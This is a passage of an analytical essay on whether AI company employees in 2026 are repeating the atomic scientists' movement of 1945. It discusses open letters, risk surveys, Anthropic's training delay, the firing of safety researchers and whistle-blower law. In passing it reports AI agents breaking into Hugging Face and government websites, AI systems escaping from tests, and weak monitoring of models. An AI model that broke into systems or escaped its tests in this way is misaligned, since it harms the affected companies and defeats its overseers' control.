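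Dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon over the next few days, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). This looks more like a public cascade than the July letter does. Hubinger and Marks answered Coxon by name and went well beyond the text that all three had signed in July. They might not have written such posts that week if he had stayed quiet.

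However, others had spoken out before Coxon. Hours before his post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given similar warnings a few days earlier, and Hubinger had been writing publicly about the dangers of advanced AI since at least 2019.

There was also little pluralistic ignorance for Coxon to end, at least inside the industry. One researcher told CNN that the danger was a common subject at parties in Silicon Valley, and that nobody could spend more than a few hours in that community without realizing how many people were worried. Outsiders knew much less about this worry. Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within about ten days, so it may have done more to inform the public than his colleagues.

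Some employees had a reason to speak soon, whatever their colleagues did. They told CNN that they expected to lose influence as AI improved, because a company that could replace its researchers with models would no longer need to listen to them. A researcher who waits two years for a hundred others to speak first may have little influence left by then.

### What researchers say anonymously

In 2022, before so many researchers spoke in public, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, Nolan reports. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed a larger group of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer to the general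 question was again 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Nolan notes that Hubinger's estimate is close to the 10 percent in the 2022 survey. But Hubinger was talking about the next decade, while the survey question had no deadline, which makes Hubinger's forecast much more alarming.

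The surveys show that many researchers took extinction seriously before the first big statements of 2023. The typical answer was the same in both years, so one could argue that opinion was stable and only people's willingness to express it changed. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter and more than 1,300 signed the 2026 letter, an increase that would be hard to explain by a change of belief alone. However, the two groups asked for different things, and the companies supported the later letter.

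Beliefs about the pace of AI progress were also changing. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote in July that AI was moving much faster than he had expected even a year before, and Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Both surveys were conducted too early to capture this change. They also covered people who publish academic papers on AI, most of whom do not work at the leading companies. Those who worried about extinction may have been more likely to reply.

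### What the companies did next

The July letter was addressed to the US government, but Anthropic also cited it in a blog post, which Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September. The company said that senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter, and promised to say more about how it would contribute to pacing. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the temporary changes "a good first step" but wanted companies to slow down predictably, in ways that outsiders could verify.

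Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slower pace across the industry, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed to his proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further, proposing legislation to govern the pace and announcing that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

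Amodei considered a delay of a month and a half substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after its stock market debut, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

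It is unclear how far the employees were responsible. Amodei presented the decision as the company's own, and he had signed the July letter himself, so he may have wanted a slower pace whatever his staff thought. On 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) supported several of Amodei's legislative proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thought the safety standard Anthropic was setting for other companies was still "woefully inadequate".

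Outsiders also could not tell how much the delay had set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company might have finished training one set of models and be using the gap for work it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were only pretending to slow down, an employee would blow the whistle.

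## Where the comparison with AI researchers holds and where it fails

The commenter who expected an Anthropic employee to blow the whistle assumed that insiders will speak up when something is wrong. Writers who compare AI researchers with the atomic scientists often assume this too. In full, their argument would be:

- Many people who built the bomb had worries that they kept from the public, and so do many people who build AI.
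- In 1945 something made speaking less costly, and something has done or will do the same at AI companies.
- Each atomic scientist who spoke made the next more likely to speak, and AI researchers affect one another in the same way.
- AI researchers will therefore probably go from private worry to a public campaign that changes policy, as the atomic scientists did.

The claim that each speaker encouraged the next is the weakest part of the argument, even for 1945. The atomic scientists' movement began with news that reached everyone at once, and a cascade probably only added to its later growth. The 1945 case therefore gives little reason to expect a cascade among AI researchers, though the letters of 2026 may give other reasons. The two groups also differed in several ways that affect how willing people are to speak.

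| | Atomic scientists, 1945 | AI company employees, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of speaking | Prison, the draft, seeming disloyal in wartime | Dismissal, lost shares, breach of contract |
| Colleagues' opinions | One secret poll at one laboratory | Published surveys and a letter with more than 1,200 signers |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Escaped AI agents and misuse, but nothing close to extinction |
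| Leaders | Mostly supported the government's bill | Several signed their employees' letter |
| Main request | Control of a weapon that already worked | A way to slow work they are still doing |
| Other jobs | Universities, with new prestige | Rival companies, universities and nonprofits |

### What writers infer from the parallel

In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, the ethics professor Michael Posner (2026) writes that the bomb's builders had deep concerns "almost from the outset" but felt powerless, and that AI engineers are now raising alarms just as they did. His account overstates how early and how widely the bomb's builders worried, especially at Los Alamos.

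Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* notes that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent, while warnings about AI have been "clear, public, and unequivocal" for years and companies have kept racing. The article concludes that countries should stop competing over AI. Its evidence also counts against the last step of the argument, because it suggests that people can speak freely for years without changing policy.

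The political scientist John Mark Hansen, who wrote about the Met Lab in The Atlantic, drew three lessons from it: nobody can take back scientific knowledge, governments can still regulate its effects, and civilians should make the main decisions in the open. He compared companies' private ownership of ideas to the Army's secrecy, since both keep the public from taking part in those decisions. The comparison holds for limits on what outsiders can learn, but it fails for punishment, because a company cannot send an employee to prison for giving an interview.

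In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper compares Joseph Rotblat with Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI, and Suchir Balaji, who resigned from OpenAI. Both objected to training AI on copyrighted work without paying for it, which is very different from Rotblat's reason for leaving the Manhattan Project. Cooper's better example is Google's Project Maven, a contract to develop AI for military drones. Employees protested in 2018, and Google eventually dropped the project. Cooper concludes that society should honor such people, because most scientists care about their legacy and will imitate whoever wins the prizes.

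### What is still hidden

At Chicago in July 1945, a chemist could not find out how 150 colleagues had voted on the use of the bomb. AI researchers today can read surveys of thousands of their peers, and the heads of the main AI companies have said publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Pluralistic ignorance therefore explains much less about AI companies than about the wartime laboratories. However, Jacob Coxon's claim that senior people tone down their views for reporters suggests that some of it remains among outsiders.

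What AI employees know about their own companies is less visible to the public than their opinions. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, which cites the New York Times and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A survey of researchers' opinions would not have revealed the warning.

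The atomic scientists had less need to reveal secrets than AI researchers do. After the Smyth report, they could use facts the government had published to argue that other countries would soon have bombs. An employee in the AI industry who wants to show that a particular company is being careless usually has to disclose something confidential.

### What speaking costs an AI employee

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to show how companies can keep former employees quiet without a court or a censor.

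Some Google DeepMind employees in London still have contracts that forbid them to criticize Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report. Google says it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has changed its terms for new ones. Current employees want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts because, despite an executive's assurance, they are still unsure what they can say. The two who spoke to the Post did so anonymously.

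OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, probably frightened more people than any contract did. OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

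*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". All three commentators are on the researchers' side, since they help whistle-blowers or have worked inside an AI company. OpenAI has published little evidence for its version.

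The dismissals could raise other employees' thresholds for speaking out, whichever side is right. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three wrote that OpenAI's statements about them had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They had an interest in saying so, but their claim is plausible, because an employee who does not know which conversation got the three fired may avoid all such conversations.

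These risks are far smaller than the ones in 1945, when a scientist who talked to a newspaper could go to prison and could seem to be endangering soldiers. But the end of the war removed most of the atomic scientists' reasons for silence within a few weeks, and nothing similar is in sight for AI. Competition gives employees a reason to keep working, much as the fear of a German bomb did, but Germany's surrender ended that fear, and an AI company's rivals are unlikely to give up. Axios reported that one signer of the July letter, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

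Leaving also works differently for AI researchers. Scientists who returned to universities in the autumn of 1945 escaped the Army's control and kept their new fame. An AI researcher can easily find another job, but often at a rival company with similar contracts, and may have to give up unvested shares to take it. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 might make leaving easier, because the company has less to threaten employees with once they can sell their shares. But anyone who keeps the shares will lose money if a warning lowers the price.

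### Whistle-blower law in the United States and the European Union

No single federal law protects American whistle-blowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees. Protections for private employees generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports that somebody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and told a government body about it. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person, because the danger was not obviously illegal.

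California's 2025 law for AI companies, SB 53, protects warnings about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who worked on training models, could easily fall outside it. Congress might also suspend the law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years, though a final version could spare the whistle-blower rules.

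Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would forbid employers to punish people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, and would protect warnings about substantial and specific dangers even if nobody had broken a law. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows it still in committee, with only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor.

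In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. This gave the protections their best chance of a vote, since Congress has to pass that bill and the prospects for a separate AI law were poor. In *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, St. George (2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

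From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends an existing whistle-blower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Like most American state laws, the directive protects people who report violations, not dangers in general. However, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting this duty is a violation that employees can report. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces an imminent danger. But most employees of the leading companies work in the United States, and DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU.

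SB 53 and the Senate bill cover reports to employers and the government, but not open letters or interviews. Similar laws in 1945 would have protected Szilard when he petitioned the President, but not Robert Wilson when he wrote to the *New York Times*. They would have made official channels safer to use, but would not have required officials to listen. If the 1945 movement is a guide, employees whose protected reports go unanswered will want to tell the public, and American law offers them little protection if they do.

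### Danger, leaders and demands

By the autumn of 1945 nobody had to prove that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. AI has done several kinds of harm, but none on that scale. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers and, according to Koch, also attacked government websites. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) lists news reports that Iran had used Anthropic's AI to target American warships and that the company had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons. These incidents show that AI systems can escape from tests and that people misuse them, but not that AI will become uncontrollable and kill everyone.

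AI employees in 2026 therefore have more in common with Franck's committee in June 1945 than with the scientists who lobbied Congress that October. Like the committee, they are predicting a danger the public has not seen. After Hiroshima, the atomic scientists' main warning was still a forecast, because the arms race had hardly begun. But the bomb's effects made people take it seriously, and AI employees have no evidence as persuasive.

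AI researchers have had much more help from their leaders than the atomic scientists had. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. An employee took little risk by signing beneath their names. Oppenheimer and Lawrence, by contrast, did not join their junior staff in opposing the May-Johnson bill.

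When signing requires little sacrifice, a signature is weak evidence of how worried the signer is. Coxon's resignation, which cost him shares, is better evidence of conviction than a thousand signatures on a text that OpenAI helped to word. Leaders who approve of one letter also do not necessarily approve of everything else employees might do. OpenAI fired the three researchers about two months after its chief scientist signed the letter, and two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with outside evaluators.

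The two groups differ most in what they asked for. The atomic scientists had finished the bomb and were mostly leaving the project, so international control would have restricted work that many of them no longer did. AI employees are asking for the means to slow work they are still doing, which pays their salaries and gives their shares value. Many other people would also lose money, since Axios estimates that a third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI. Employees could therefore face stronger resistance than the War Department offered in 1945, some of it from their colleagues.

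AI researchers also have more power than the atomic scientists had by October 1945. Striking physicists could not have undone the bomb, but AI companies still need their researchers. Google dropped Project Maven partly because it could not easily ignore the people it expected to do the work. This power may shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, which is one reason some employees give for speaking soon.

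### The case against the parallel

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the 1945 movement, brought together more than 60 experts on AI and nuclear weapons. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the experts found the comparison "informative and incomplete". Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept tight control of them, while private companies develop AI, mostly for customers. The effects of a nuclear explosion are certain and fairly well understood, but the risks of AI are uncertain and keep changing.

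Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in a paper for the same meeting, explained why control would be harder. Only a few materials can fuel a bomb, and inspectors can work out how much of each is dangerous. The danger of an AI system depends on its data, design and training methods as well as the computer chips used to train it, so nobody can name a dangerous quantity of chips with the same confidence, although people sometimes compare chips with bomb materials. Panda also thought AI might never have a "Hiroshima moment" and might instead spread gradually, as electricity did.

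If Panda is right, AI employees may never experience a common shock as large as the one that started the 1945 movement. They would have to act on a series of smaller incidents, each of which critics could dismiss. They also disagree about the danger. Franck's committee argued about politics and timing, but its members had little doubt that a bomb would explode. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost zero to 90 percent, so a campaign has to convince the public of the danger as well as the remedy.

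AI researchers could still start a cascade, because people can encourage one another to speak whether or not they are right. But while a long list of names gives an outsider good evidence for their conclusion if the people on it reached it independently, it mainly shows that speaking had become easier if most of them spoke because others had.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says that talk of slowing frontier AI development protects the company from competitors. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) points to the airlines, which captured the Civil Aeronautics Board so thoroughly that it never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. A licensing system for AI could protect today's leaders in the same way.

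*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a more careful argument that does not assume anyone is lying. Amodei may sincerely fear a race, Karpf writes, but his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a summary of the argument, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Outside monitors would not be enough by themselves, because bank regulators are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei proposed legislation two months later, which answers part of this criticism but leaves the conflict of interest in place.

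The charge of self-interest fits executives better than it fits Kokotajlo or Coxon, who risked or gave up large sums. In 1945 the atomic scientists wanted freedom for their own research, but they were opposing the War Department and their former directors. In July 2026, by contrast, the employees wanted the same thing as two of the leading companies, so it is much harder to tell whose interests the letter served.

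The atomic scientists' later history is a closer parallel. *Strange Stability* (2026), by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, is about physicists who publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. According to Matias's essay on the book, one of them was Hans Bethe, a leading Los Alamos physicist. In 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin sent *Scientific American* a draft in favor of a weapon, and the magazine's editors steered them into writing against it. Both had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Matias suspects that some of today's warnings about AI are an attempt to build a similar network of well-paid experts. Bethe's published arguments may still have been right, but this history is a good reason to ask AI's critics, inside and outside the companies, who pays them.

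### Atomic scientists free to speak, and AI employees sworn to secrecy

If the government had let the project's scientists publish their opinions in June 1945, while the war with Japan continued, Szilard would probably have done so at once. Franck's committee would have had a harder choice. It wanted the government to decide carefully how the world first learned of the bomb, and a newspaper article would have taken that decision away. Publishing might also have started the arms race that members hoped to delay.

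In July 1945, about 28 percent of the roughly 250 scientists at Chicago signed Szilard's petition. Fewer would probably have signed one published in a newspaper, since publicly criticizing the government while soldiers prepared to invade Japan would have taken more courage than signing a confidential petition. But the published names would have encouraged some of the others, so perhaps several dozen people at Chicago would have spoken out before Hiroshima. Hardly anyone at Los Alamos would have joined them, because everyone there was working toward the test. Parker and Ballantine at Oak Ridge might have published their counterpetition. A movement of hundreds would still have had to wait until the war ended. Most AI employees are now in roughly the position these scientists would have been in, free to give their opinions while the race continues.

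Suppose the US government had put advanced AI research under wartime secrecy at the start of 2026. This is not entirely far-fetched, since in April hundreds of Google's AI researchers sent their chief executive a letter urging him to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Under full secrecy, they could not have sent that letter to the press. Organizers could not have collected more than 1,100 names across several companies, and Coxon's colleagues could not have replied to him in public. Researchers could still have petitioned the President through official channels, but they would have had no way of knowing whether he had read the petition.

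Secrecy would still have been less complete than in 1945. The surveys and the extinction statement of 2023 were already public, so employees would have known that many colleagues were worried. Academics and former employees could have kept discussing the danger in general terms. Victims would have revealed some accidents, as Hugging Face did when it announced the July breach before OpenAI disclosed it. But the public would not have heard from the people who had seen the warning signs. If the government had then lifted the rules on a single day, hundreds of employees might have spoken within weeks. It would have been as hard to tell whether any of them had been waiting for others to speak as it is for the scientists of August 1945.
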